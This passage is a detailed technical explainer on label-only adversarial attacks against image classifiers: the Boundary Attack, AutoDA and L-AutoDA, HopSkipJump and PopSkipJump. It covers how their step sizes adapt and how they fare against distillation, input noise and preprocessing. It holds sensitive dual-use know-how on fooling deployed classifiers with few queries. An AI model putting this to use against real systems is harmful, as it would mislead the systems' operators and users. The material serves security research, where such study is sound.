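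Returning to the boundary can help when an attack has more queries. Under the same limit, the Triangle Attack's success rate stayed below 60% even with 10,000 queries. Wang and colleagues then made a version that switched after 2,000 queries to estimating gradients, a method that relies on labels close to the boundary. Its success rate reached 95% with 7,000 queries.

### Searching for a better proposal automatically

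Fu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *AutoDA*, tested how much the choice of proposal matters by having a computer write new ones. They kept the Boundary Attack's loop fixed and searched for short programs to propose the next image. Each program could combine the original image, the current adversarial image and a sample of Gaussian noise using ten basic mathematical operations, but could not contain loops. The Boundary Attack's own proposal can be written in this form.

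The search was mostly random. Over 50 runs, it generated about 125 billion programs. A first check discarded the 45.475% that did not use all three inputs, and a second discarded another 54.497% that did not bring the image closer to the original. Fu and colleagues tried the remaining 0.028%, about 35 million programs, on a small, fast classifier that distinguished two categories of CIFAR-10 image. They ran each program for 100 steps and gave the best one in each batch a longer trial of 10,000 steps.

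A program's score was the final distance from the original divided by the starting distance. The best score in each run averaged 0.01797, with a standard deviation of 0.00043, so independent runs ended with almost equally good programs. The two best programs overall had 10 and 13 statements.

Fu and colleagues then tested these two on larger CIFAR-10 networks and found them much stronger than the Boundary Attack. For about the first 7,000 queries, the two also made faster progress than Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that estimates which directions reduce the distance to the boundary, but Sign-OPT ended with slightly smaller perturbations. Fu and colleagues describe the overall performance as comparable with the best attacks designed by people.

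Their slides also suggest that the human-designed attacks are nearly optimal within the search space. That seems unlikely for the Boundary Attack, which fits the template and lost clearly. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better, but they estimate gradients and don't fit the template. The result suggests that the accept-or-reject loop can perform much better with another proposal, though some of the improvement may also come from the new attacks' different method of adjusting their step size.

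Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *L-AutoDA*, replaced the random search with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which is weak by current standards. In each of 20 rounds, it wrote ten candidate programs by combining and modifying the best earlier ones. They scored each program by the average distance between its adversarial images and the originals after 8,000 queries, using only eight CIFAR-10 images, and then tested the winner on 1,000 images. The table gives the mean L2 distance, with the share of images whose distance was below 0.5 in brackets.

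| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.91 (14.7%) | 1.09 (26.2%) | 0.45 (65.5%) |
| HopSkipJump | 2.05 (9.2%) | 1.28 (16.1%) | 0.90 (24.6%) |
| L-AutoDA | 1.52 (0.0%) | 0.62 (0.5%) | 0.34 (80.3%) |

At 2,500 queries, L-AutoDA had the smallest average distance but no successes. Its results varied little between images, with a standard deviation of 0.13 compared with 1.27 for the Boundary Attack, which had already done well on some images but much worse on others. L-AutoDA's late success also fits how Guo and colleagues chose it, since they judged programs only after 8,000 queries. HopSkipJump's poor results are a reason for caution, because researchers usually present it as an improvement on the Boundary Attack. Its settings may not have suited this test.

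The winning program is simple. Apart from two small correction terms, it proposes

x + s(o − x) + s·g,

where g is Gaussian noise and s is an adjustable step size. There is no projection, so a proposal can end up farther from o, and the template has to check the distance as well as the label. This is again a (1+1) evolution strategy with a pull towards the original, close to what Dong and colleagues had designed by hand.

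Recent papers mostly mention the Boundary Attack as a starting point. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls it a heuristic random walk and says later attacks improved on it by estimating the direction perpendicular to the boundary. *GuidedRay* (2026) credits it with introducing the label-only setting, although the watermark attacks came first.

Sparse attacks, which try to change as few pixels as possible, still use a similar rule for keeping images. *RLGPA* (2026) describes two earlier methods, Pointwise and SparseEvo, that start with many altered pixels and gradually restore them to their original values while the image stays adversarial. Pointwise restores them greedily, while SparseEvo evolves a map of which pixels to leave altered. Like AutoDA, both methods still require the image to remain adversarial but change how the attack chooses what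 to try next.

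## Adjusting the two step sizes

Large steps save queries deep inside the adversarial region but fail nearly every time at the boundary, so no single pair of values for δ and ε suits a whole run. Brendel and colleagues therefore adjust both values as the attack proceeds, based on how many recent steps produced an image that was still adversarial.

### The rule in the paper

The attack adjusts δ based on the share of recent sideways candidates (images after the orthogonal step but before the source step) that are still adversarial. It reduces δ if the share is much lower than 50% and increases δ if the share is close to 50% or higher.

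The 50% figure comes from a symmetry. If the current image lies on a flat decision boundary, every sideways step to the adversarial side has an equally likely opposite step to the other side, so about half the candidates should stay adversarial. Brendel and colleagues take a much lower share as a sign that the step is too long for the attack to treat the boundary as flat. A share far above half usually means the image is still well inside the adversarial region, where longer steps are safe.

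The attack sets ε in a similar way. It measures what fraction of the candidates that passed the sideways test are still adversarial after the move towards o, then reduces ε if that fraction is too low and increases it if too high. Brendel and colleagues give no target for this fraction, but Wiyatno and colleagues again suggest about half. They also describe changing δ by multiplying it by fixed factors, one above 1 to increase it and one below 1 to decrease it.

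How far a source step can go depends on the angle at which the line to o meets the boundary. The image can travel a long way before crossing if the line runs almost parallel to the boundary, but it can hardly move if the line meets the boundary head-on, as it does at the nearest adversarial image. ε therefore has to shrink towards zero as the attack approaches that image, and Brendel and colleagues use this as the signal to stop. A tiny ε doesn't prove that the attack has found the smallest possible perturbation, though, because a local minimum or a run of bad luck can also shrink ε.

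### The link to trust-region methods

Brendel and colleagues took the idea from trust-region methods, a family of optimisation algorithms. These algorithms replace a complicated function with a simple approximation, often quadratic, and rely on it only within a certain radius of the current point. They use the approximation to choose a promising point within that radius, evaluate the real function there, and compare the actual improvement with the predicted one. The radius grows if the two agree well and shrinks if they don't.

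The step size δ in the Boundary Attack loosely corresponds to the radius in a trust-region algorithm. The attack approximates the boundary as flat, so half the sideways candidates should remain adversarial. It uses this prediction only to set the length of the step, and picks the direction at random without estimating which way the boundary faces. A trust-region algorithm also uses its approximation to decide where to go next.

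*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), a paper on defences that keep a record of past queries, gives a simpler version of the rule, which increases δ if the share of adversarial candidates is too high and otherwise decreases it. This version works only if the cut-off for "too high" is below 50%. With a cut-off of exactly 50%, δ would keep shrinking even at a perfectly flat boundary.

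### Survival at a flat boundary

A simplified model shows why. The papers do not contain this calculation. Suppose the decision boundary is a flat hyperplane at distance D from the original image o, and every image on or beyond it is adversarial. The smallest adversarial perturbation then has length D and is perpendicular to the boundary. Let w be the unit vector in that direction, and define the height of an image x as (x − o)·w, its distance from o in the direction w. An image is adversarial if its height is at least D.

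If the current image lies exactly on the boundary, at distance r from o, then its height is D, and the angle θ between its perturbation and w satisfies cos θ = D/r. This angle is close to 90° far from the best solution and 0° at the best solution.

The orthogonal step now changes the height in two ways:

1. The sideways move has length δr and is perpendicular to the current perturbation. The part of w that is also perpendicular to the perturbation has length sin θ. A random direction in n dimensions has a component of about Z/√n along any fixed direction, where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The move therefore changes the height by about δ·r·sin θ·Z/√n, which is as likely to be a loss as a gain.
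2. The projection back to distance r divides the height by √(1 + δ²), which lowers it by about D·δ²/2. This is always a loss.

The candidate survives if the first change outweighs the second:

δ·r·sin θ·Z/√n > D·δ²/2.

Dividing both sides by δr and replacing D/r with cos θ gives Z > (δ√n/2)·cot θ. The probability of survival is therefore about

Φ( −(δ√n/2)·cot θ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The approximation assumes that δ is small and n is large, and it ignores clipping.

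The table gives the survival rate for δ = 0.01 at two image sizes: 150,528 values for ImageNet and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels.

| Distance r from the original | ImageNet size | CIFAR-10 size |
|---|---|---|
| 10D | 42% | 49% |
| 2D | 13% | 44% |
| 1.1D | 0.001% | 27% |
| 1.01D | practically 0% | 2.5% |

At ImageNet size, an attack that kept δ at 0.01 would work well at first and then almost stop making progress. At r = 10D, a typical sideways move changes the height by 0.00026D and the projection lowers it by 0.00005D, so the projection matters little. At r = 1.1D, the projection still lowers the height by 0.00005D, but the typical change is only 0.000012D. Only about one candidate in 90,000 is then still adversarial before the source step.

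The boundary in this model is flat everywhere, so the failures come from the sphere around o on which the candidates lie. Near the best solution, the boundary almost touches that sphere, and nearly every sideways step along the sphere lands below the boundary. A low survival rate can therefore mean either that the boundary is curved or that the attack is close to its goal. Reducing δ is the remedy in both cases, so the rule works even where Brendel and colleagues' explanation for it does not apply.

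The formula also shows why a cut-off at exactly 50% is a problem. Since cot θ is positive, an image on the boundary has a survival rate below 50% for every δ greater than zero. In practice the image usually sits slightly inside the adversarial region, which raises the rate, but the attack uses up this margin as it moves the image towards o.

### Does δ need adjusting at all?

In *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021), an earlier paper on their automatic search for new attacks, Fu and colleagues report, however, that in their experience keeping δ fixed makes a negligible difference if its initial value is suitable, so only ε needs adjusting.

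Image size probably explains much of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks, where the flat-boundary model predicts that 27% of candidates still survive at r = 1.1D with δ = 0.01. At that size, a fixed δ causes serious trouble only in the last few per cent of the distance, and an experiment with limited queries might not reveal it. At ImageNet size, the same δ becomes a problem much earlier. A smaller fixed value would work for longer, but it would slow the attack at the start, when large sideways steps are most useful. Fixing δ is therefore reasonable for small images, but it is a poor choice for an attacker who wants the smallest perturbation of a large image.

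Dong and colleagues made a similar simplification in their Evolutionary Attack. They set the spread of the random noise to 0.01 times the current distance and adjusted only μ, the strength of the pull towards the original. If μ is too large, the new image tends to cross the boundary and few attempts succeed, while if it is too small, most attempts succeed but bring the image only slightly closer to the original.

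### The one-fifth success rule

Dong and colleagues handle this trade-off with a rule decades older than the Boundary Attack. In (1+1) evolution strategies, the rule increases the step size when more than a fifth of the children are better than their parents and decreases it when fewer are. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) credits the idea to three independent sources: Ingo Rechenberg, Luc Devroye, and Michael Schumer with Kenneth Steiglitz.

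Very short steps succeed about half the time but gain almost nothing, and very long ones hardly ever succeed, so progress is fastest in between, at some success rate below one half. This reasoning does not involve decision boundaries. The best rate depends on the function. For the sphere function, the squared distance to a target point, it is about 27% in many dimensions. In a narrow corridor, where progress is possible along one direction and any step through a wall fails, it is about 18%. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) describes one fifth as a compromise between the two. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) reports instead that Rechenberg found a rate of about 20% to be best for the sphere itself.

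The first implementations of the rule measured the success rate over several iterations and then adjusted the step size, much as the Boundary Attack does. Later ones adjust the step size after every attempt. For example, they can multiply it by 1.5 after each success and divide it by the fourth root of 1.5, about 1.11, after each failure. One success and four failures then cancel out, so the step size is stable only when one attempt in five succeeds.

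Dong and colleagues use the formula

μ ← μ·exp(p − 1/5),

where p is the recent success rate. If every recent attempt failed, μ falls by 18%. If every one succeeded, it more than doubles. According to *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, the original code applies this once every 30 attempts.

Fu and colleagues aim for a 25% success rate in their own attacks and adjust the step size after every attempt. They keep a running success rate that gives 95% weight to its previous value and 5% to the latest result, and they limit how fast the step size can change. Over ten attempts, the step size roughly halves if the running rate stays near zero and grows to at most 1.5 times its value if the rate stays near one.

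### Is half the right target?

The one-fifth rule and the Boundary Attack's rule are hard to compare directly because one fifth refers to complete attempts that make progress, whereas Brendel and colleagues' 50% refers to sideways candidates, which are no closer to the original than before. The flat-boundary model allows a fairer comparison, using another calculation that is not in the papers.

After a source step, the height falls by a further fraction ε. A complete proposal therefore passes if

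Z > (ε + δ²/2)·√n / (δ·tan θ).

The average progress per attempt is ε multiplied by the probability of passing. For a given ε, the condition is easiest to meet when δ = √(2ε), which makes the source step and the projection lower the image by the same amount. With ε and δ related this way, average progress is greatest at δ ≈ 1.19·tan θ/√n.

With these values, about 28% of sideways candidates pass, and about 42% of those also pass the source step, so roughly 12% of all attempts succeed. The 42% rate is close to the half that Wiyatno and colleagues suggest. The 28% rate is well below half and happens to be close to the optimum for the sphere function.

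Aiming for too high a sideways survival rate slows progress more than aiming slightly too low. If ε always takes its best value for the chosen δ, a survival rate of 20% gives 92% of the maximum progress per attempt, while 40% gives 73% and 45% gives only 43%. The advantage of lower rates is slightly larger when progress is measured per query, because every surviving candidate requires a second query.

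In this model, a program that kept half its sideways candidates adversarial would be taking steps too small to make progress. Brendel and colleagues avoid this by reducing δ only when the rate is much lower than half. Their rule would work better with a threshold around 20% than with one around 40%. These percentages assume that each attempt starts exactly on a flat boundary, so they are only a rough guide for a real network.

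The calculation also shows why δ and ε need separate adjustments. At ImageNet size, as r falls from 10D to 1.1D, the best sideways step δ falls from 0.031 to 0.0014, a factor of about 22. The best source step ε falls from 0.00047 to about 0.000001, a factor of about 470. So ε has to shrink roughly in proportion to the square of δ.

### Foolbox's settings

Foolbox 3, a later version of the toolbox, starts both step sizes at 0.01. It multiplies or divides them by 1.5 at each adjustment and updates its success statistics every ten steps. It stops after 25,000 steps, or earlier if ε falls below 10⁻⁷.

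The starting value of ε is far too large for an image already on the boundary. In the flat-boundary model with r = 10D and δ = 0.01, ε has to be divided by 1.5 eight times before even a tenth of the source steps succeed. This does little harm at the beginning of a run, when the image is usually well inside the adversarial region and a source step of 1% is safe. Once the image reaches the boundary, however, the attack has to find a smaller value by trial and error.

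To get from the starting value to the stopping threshold, the attack must reduce ε 29 more times than it increases it. If the attack kept both step sizes at their best values, it would cross the threshold at about r = 1.01D for an ImageNet image, which is 1% above the smallest possible distance, and at about 0.02% above it for a CIFAR-10 image. The same threshold is therefore stricter for small images than for large ones. In practice, attacks on large images seldom get that far within the default limit. Brendel and colleagues' attacks on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, took 1.2 million queries on average.

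An older version of Foolbox used the same starting values and the same factor of 1.5, but it ran up to 5,000 iterations and tried up to 25 directions in each, for a maximum of 125,000 trials. Foolbox 3 merges these two loops into one, so an attack with default settings may end much sooner than it did in the older version.

The documentation for Foolbox 3 lists further differences from the original code. Foolbox 3 tracks success rates slightly differently, and images attacked in the same batch can influence each other a little. It also leaves out an extra check that the original made before accepting that the attack had converged, so a few unlucky adjustments in a row are more likely to end a run early. Anyone comparing published results for the Boundary Attack should therefore check which implementation and step limit the researchers used.

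### Adjusting with few queries

Each data point the adjustment rule uses requires a query. Brunner and colleagues limited their attacks to 15,000 queries, because an attack that needs millions of queries and perhaps several hours may not be feasible against a real system. Under this limit, they found that the success statistics were very noisy and that the original adjustment scheme did more harm than good. They thought its designers had cared more about reaching near-zero perturbations than about saving queries. They give no figures for this comparison, but simple arithmetic supports their complaint.

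The Evolutionary Attack estimates its success rate from 30 attempts. If the true rate is 20%, the estimate is typically off by about 7 percentage points, so a program that reacts to every such fluctuation will often change the step size in the wrong direction. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise but delays the adjustment. Fu and colleagues' running average is a compromise, with about as much noise as a plain average over 39 attempts.

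The delay can also use up many queries. Suppose the attack reaches a flat boundary at r = 10D with both step sizes still at 0.01, and reconsiders ε after every 30 source steps. If 42% of sideways candidates survive, it needs about 71 sideways queries to get 30 source steps, or about 100 queries in total. The eight reductions of ε described above would then take about 800 queries, during which the image would barely move. That is a small share of 15,000 queries, but most of the 1,000 allowed in the 2018 contest that Brunner and colleagues entered.

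Brunner and colleagues replaced the statistics with a much simpler scheme. They start with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002, so the sideways steps are larger and the source steps smaller than in the original code. The attack counts how many proposals in a row have failed and reduces both step sizes towards zero as the count rises. It restores the starting values as soon as a proposal succeeds, and also after 50 consecutive failures, so that it cannot get stuck with steps too small to make progress.

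With these starting values, proposals passed more often and the attack got stuck less. The scheme reacts to a failure immediately and doesn't need to estimate rates. Brunner and colleagues found it very effective early in an attack, but they acknowledge that after about 10,000 queries it wastes queries by returning to large steps too often. They suggest partly restoring the original method then, or gradually lowering the step sizes during the run.

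The flat-boundary model explains this pattern. Brunner and colleagues' images have 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. At that size, the best δ is about 0.023 at r = 10D and 0.011 at r = 5D. Resetting δ to 0.05 after each success makes it about twice the best value at 10D and more than four times the best value at 5D. Each reset discards the earlier adjustment, so the attack has to fail repeatedly before δ returns to a useful size.

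Shrinking both step sizes in proportion may cause a second problem, because the ratio ε/δ stays at 0.04. The condition for a complete proposal then requires Z to exceed at least 0.04·√n/tan θ, however small the steps become. For an image on the boundary, this limits the chance of success to about 2% at r = 10D and about one in 85,000 at r = 5D. The proposal always points too steeply towards the original, and only a lower ratio can correct this. The original rule can lower the ratio because it adjusts ε separately.

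Smooth noise eases both problems because it restricts the search to fewer dimensions. This fits Brunner and colleagues' observation that the reset after 50 failures happened often with independent pixel noise but very rarely with Perlin noise.

Shi and colleagues chose a schedule that doesn't react to failures at all. They describe the step sizes of earlier attacks as constant, which overlooks the adjustment in the original paper, and point out that constant steps succeed less and less often as the perturbation shrinks. Their attack multiplies both step sizes by a fixed factor φ, slightly below 1, after every success:

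δₛ = δ₀·φˢ and εₛ = ε₀·φˢ,

where s is the number of successes so far. Here δ and ε are lengths and not fractions of the distance to the original, so the steps do not shrink automatically as the image gets closer.

This avoids noisy statistics, but it makes the choice of φ critical. The source steps form a geometric series, so their total length cannot exceed ε₀/(1 − φ), which is 100 times the first source step when φ = 0.99. If the original is much farther away than that, the steps become negligible before the image gets close, and the schedule never increases them. Starting from the result of a transfer-based attack, as Shi and colleagues do, reduces this risk because the image starts closer to the original.

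## Why the label is enough: what one yes-or-no answer reveals

At ImageNet size a gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, whereas each query gives a label-only attacker a single yes or no. The Boundary Attack can manage with so little because, close to the decision boundary, the answer depends on which way a random step happened to go. Brendel and colleagues do not set out the reasoning formally, but their algorithm relies on four premises:

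1. Close to the decision boundary, a small move can change the label.
2. A random sideways move is more likely to leave the image adversarial if it leans into the adversarial region.
3. The moves that the attack keeps therefore lean into the adversarial region on average, although the attack never computes a gradient.
4. This lean takes the image slightly away from the boundary, which makes room for a source step towards the original image o.

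The flat-boundary model gives the size of the lean. As before, a sideways move changes the image's height by about δ·r·sin θ·Z/√n, where Z is a standard normal number. If δ is small enough for the loss from the projection to be negligible, an image on the boundary stays adversarial exactly when Z is positive. Z averages zero over all draws but √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 over the positive ones. The kept moves therefore have an average lean of

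0.8·δ·r·sin θ/√n.

The papers do not contain this calculation. For an ImageNet image at r = 10D with δ = 0.01, that is 0.0002D, enough for a source step of about 0.02% of the distance. The attack can repeat this tiny gain thousands of times.

Any random move, kept or rejected, has a component of about 1/388 of its length along the useful direction. With steps this small, the label reveals only whether that component points into the adversarial region or out of it. Longer steps reveal a little more, because a move then passes only if its component into the region exceeds some minimum. At the step sizes that give the fastest progress in the model, the 12% of attempts that pass both tests have an average Z of about 1.7, roughly twice the value for small steps.

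### Where the premises can fail

How close is "close to the boundary"? Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, the paper that introduced the HopSkipJump attack, give a bound. If the image lies a distance h inside the adversarial region and a random move has length ℓ, the chance that the move crosses a flat boundary is at most

(2/c)·exp(−c²/2), with c = √(n − 2)·h/ℓ.

Suppose h is only 1% of ℓ. At ImageNet size, c is then about 3.9 and the chance of crossing is at most one in 3,600. Almost every answer will be "still adversarial", so the attacker learns very little from it. An answer gives one bit of information when yes and no are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when one of them has a probability of 99%.

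The Boundary Attack needs no special procedure when the answers are uninformative, because its source steps move the image towards the boundary until the answers become informative.

A curved boundary can break the link between lean and survival. Over a move of length ℓ, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from a flat one by about ℓ²/2R, while the typical lean is ℓ·sin θ/√n. Far from the best solution, where sin θ is close to 1, the bend exceeds the lean once the move is longer than about R/194 at ImageNet size. (This rough calculation is not from the papers, and R reflects the curvature averaged over all sideways directions. A boundary that bends sharply in a few directions and is flat in the others hardly affects a random move.) Halving the length of the move halves the lean but quarters the bend, so on a smooth boundary the link always holds for short enough moves. This is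 a reason to shrink δ when few candidates survive.

Even on a flat boundary, the room for a step toward the source image shrinks to zero as θ approaches zero, which happens at the nearest adversarial image and at any local minimum of the distance to the source.

This assumes that the answers are reliable and that the classifier responds to the exact image the attacker submitted. Noise and preprocessing violate those assumptions and harm the attack much more than curvature does.

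### The rejected proposals also contain a direction

Kept moves tend to point into the adversarial region and rejected moves tend to point out of it, so the reverse of a rejected move is just as useful as a kept one. The Boundary Attack discards rejected moves, which Chen and colleagues identify as one source of its inefficiency.

HopSkipJump uses both kinds of answer. It first runs a binary search to bring the current image x close to the boundary. It then draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, submits the images x + ρ·u_b for a small radius ρ, and records φ_b = +1 for each image that is adversarial and −1 for each that is not. The estimated direction is

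v = (1/B)·(φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B).

The attack reverses the sign of each direction that led out of the adversarial region before adding it to the sum. The components parallel to the boundary point in different directions and partly cancel, while the perpendicular components add up. The attack then takes a long step along v, halving the step until the result is adversarial, and runs another binary search towards o.

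The direction perpendicular to the boundary is also the direction of a gradient. Let S(x) be the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the original label, so that S is zero on the boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected value of v makes an angle with the gradient of S whose cosine is at least

1 − 9L²ρ²n² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where L limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. As ρ shrinks, the systematic error vanishes. The attacker needs neither S nor its gradient to compute v, but the bound does explain their choice of a very small ρ, the current distance divided by n.

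The random error is much larger. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, a version of the attack for unreliable classifiers, give an approximation for the expected cosine between v and the true direction:

1 / √( 1 + (n − 1)/(α²B) ).

For exact answers at a flat boundary, α² is 2/π, or about 0.64. With n = 150,528, a single answer gives a cosine of 0.002, and B = 100 answers give 0.021, which corresponds to an angle of 88.8°. The cosine is ten times as large with a hundred answers because accuracy grows with the square root of B. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 79,000 answers.

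An estimate only 1.2° away from perpendicular is still useful in the flat-boundary model. At r = 10D, an attacker who sums 100 signed sideways directions and moves the best distance along the result can shorten the perturbation by about 2%. A hundred attempts of the Boundary Attack, with its best step sizes and one query each, shorten it by about 0.5%. By this comparison, which is not from the papers, using the discarded information shortens the perturbation by up to four times as much. The comparison leaves out the queries HopSkipJump spends on its binary search and on choosing a step length.

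Chen and colleagues correct for images that are not quite on the boundary by subtracting the mean answer from every φ_b before averaging. If 90 of 100 answers are +1, the plain average consists mostly of random directions that got +1 only because the image was some distance from the boundary. Subtracting the mean, here 0.8, gives each of the 90 common answers a weight of 0.2 and each of the 10 rare ones a weight of −1.8, so each rare, more informative answer counts nine times as much as a common one.

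An attacker can learn the direction of the gradient from the labels, but not its length, because multiplying S by a thousand or a thousandth doesn't change any label. Several defences against gradient-based attacks did little more than change this scale.

### The defensive distillation experiment

Defensive distillation modifies the last stage of a network, the softmax, which turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

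pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / ( exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … ).

T is the temperature, and a high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network, the teacher, at a high T, then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's probabilities at the same T. When the second network goes into use, the defender sets T back to 1.

The last step creates the apparent robustness. Take a network trained at T = 100 that gives a correct label 99.3% probability against a single rival. That requires a difference of 5 between the two values of z/T, and so a difference of 500 between the scores themselves. At T = 1 the rival's probability is exp(−500), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The softmax is then saturated. The gradient of the usual training loss is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities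 and the correct answer, so it is zero as well, and an attack that follows this gradient has nowhere to go. (The temperature and probability are illustrative.)

The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later raised it almost back to its original level by taking gradients of the scores instead of the loss.

Changing the temperature does not change the label. Dividing all the class scores by the same positive number preserves their order, so the boundary, where the two highest scores are equal, does not move. Brendel and colleagues confirmed this by running the Boundary Attack on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They gave the attack only the top label and compared it with the fast gradient sign method. The attack scores below are medians over the attacked images of the squared L2 length divided by the number of pixel values, so lower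 scores mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Brendel and colleagues call the perturbations fairly similar for distilled and undistilled networks. That description fits MNIST, where the L2 length rises by 8%, from about 1.68 to 1.81. On CIFAR-10, the score more than doubles and the length rises by about half, from 0.13 to 0.20. Temperature cannot explain this increase because it does not move the boundary. But the distilled network was trained separately and has its own boundary, which may lie somewhat farther from the images, or the walk may have ended at points farther away than necessary. One network of each kind is not enough to tell which. Even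 a perturbation of length 0.20, spread over 3,072 values, changes a typical value by less than one brightness level.

Chen and colleagues found the same on MNIST with HopSkipJump. With 2,000 queries to a distilled network, it found adversarial versions of 91% of images within an L2 distance of 3.0 from the originals. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it performed about as well as Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack.

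They also attacked a network that had been trained on adversarial images, a defense called adversarial training. They used a version of HopSkipJump that limits the change to any pixel value, here to 0.3. After 50,000 queries, it had succeeded on 99% of images for the distilled network but only 11% for the adversarially trained one. A gradient-based attack succeeded on 7.4% of images for the adversarially trained network. The label-only attack's results therefore distinguished a network that was hard to fool from one whose gradients were merely hard to use, as Brendel and colleagues had hoped such attacks would.

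### Are label-only attacks "immune"?

Brendel and colleagues write that decision-based attacks "are immune to such defences", referring to gradient masking. The claim is exactly right for a defence that changes only the temperature, because every image keeps its label. An attack using the same random numbers would therefore submit the same images and end with the same result.

The claim is too broad for gradient masking in general, because the paper's experiment covers only distillation. The paper also mentions a network trained to push its internal units to their extreme values until the gradients vanish, but reports no run of the Boundary Attack on it. The attack should work well there, since small moves can still change the label at the boundary when the gradients vanish. Other defences mask gradients by adding randomness or rounding the input, which alters the answers a label-only attack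 depends on.

About randomness Brendel and colleagues were more cautious, and claimed only a "potential" to withstand it better.

### When some answers are wrong

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this potential by making an MNIST classifier return a random wrong label in 5% of queries. They measured the distance from the original image to the true boundary along each attack's final direction. For the Boundary Attack, the noise made the median distance 34 times as large. Sending every query three times and taking the majority answer did not help, although it tripled the number of queries to about 83,000.

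The run collapses because the acceptance rule has no protection against lucky passes. Once a false "adversarial" answer has let the image leave the adversarial region, further proposals pass mainly by luck, whichever direction they move the image, so selection no longer favours useful moves. Three votes reduce the chance of a false pass from 5% to about 0.7%, but a run has some 27,500 majority answers, so there are still many chances for one. By the same arithmetic, which is not in the paper, making even one false pass unlikely over a whole run would take about eleven votes per question.

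An attack that averages its answers tolerates wrong ones far better. If a fraction ν of the yes-or-no answers is wrong, the factor α in the formula for the cosine is multiplied by 1 − 2ν. With ν = 5%, the attacker needs 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 times as many answers to find an equally good direction. HopSkipJump itself did worse than this estimate suggests, and its median distance grew 3.5-fold, partly because one wrong answer can ruin its binary search.

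PopSkipJump replaces that search with one that estimates where the two answers become equally likely and how noisy they are. It then calculates how many directions to average. When 5% of the labels were wrong, its median distance rose by only 5% and its queries rose by 25%, close to what the formula predicts.

Real defences add noise to the image rather than the label. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021), Byun, Go and Kim added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel value before classification. This lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on ordinary images only from 91.3% to 90.6%, but it cut the Boundary Attack's success rate within 10,000 queries from 84.6% to 20.0%. The attack succeeded if it found an adversarial image within an L2 distance of 1 from the original. Noise a tenth as large left accuracy almost unchanged and still reduced the success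 rate to 61.3%.

The flat-boundary model shows why so little noise does so much damage. Independent noise with standard deviation σ shifts the image's height by about σ, whatever the number of pixels, whereas only about 1/√n of a sideways move affects the height. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1, well above the boundary's closest approach, a move with δ = 0.01 changes the height by about 0.00018. Noise of 0.01 is 55 times as large. An ordinary photograph is usually far enough from any boundary for a shift of 0.01 not to matter, but the attack works right where it does. (The papers do not make this comparison.)

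Byun and colleagues also let the attacker repeat each query ten times and take a vote. The Boundary Attack then succeeded on 32.9% of images. This is unsurprising if the noise is 55 times the signal, because ten votes improve the signal-to-noise ratio only about threefold.

They also argue that averaging might fail because a network is non-linear, so its average output over noisy copies of an image can differ from its output on the clean image. Their example is F(x) = x₁² + … + xₙ², which is 0 at the origin but averages nσ² with noise, or about 15 for an ImageNet-sized input with σ = 0.01. However, the attacker doesn't need to recover the noiseless network. The deployed system includes the noise, so the relevant boundary is where that system's two most likely answers are equally frequent, which is why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measure success against it.

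On MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropout, Gaussian input noise, and random cropping and resizing gave almost no extra robustness against PopSkipJump, though the attack sometimes needed up to a million queries per image at the strongest noise. Probing farther from the boundary helps because longer probes produce a larger change in height, which is easier to distinguish from the noise, but curvature limits their length.

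The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Byun and colleagues show that when queries are limited, noise defeats attacks designed for exact answers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that noise does not defeat an attacker who plans for it and is willing to make more queries. Both results count against the original Boundary Attack.

Chen and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2019, when they listed randomness among the things that do not stop their attack, HopSkipJump. Their evidence came from testing it against a defence that classifies many random points around the submitted image and returns the majority label. This was a mild test, because the majority vote averages out most of the noise before the attacker sees the label. Even so, they had to make the binary search coarser to keep the attack stable.

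### Resizing and rounding before classification

Most deployed systems alter an image before the network processes it. They crop it to a square, shrink it to a standard size, or decode it from a compressed file. These steps are usually deterministic, so they don't make any answer wrong. But they turn many different submitted images into the same network input, and moving between those images cannot change the label.

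In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) compared attacks that ignored a preprocessing step with attacks that took it into account. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and tuned each attack separately for each preprocessing step. The table shows the Boundary Attack's mean L2 distance in the untargeted setting.

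| Preprocessing step | Attack ignores the step | Attack accounts for the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 21.2 | 4.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 32.7 | 7.4 |
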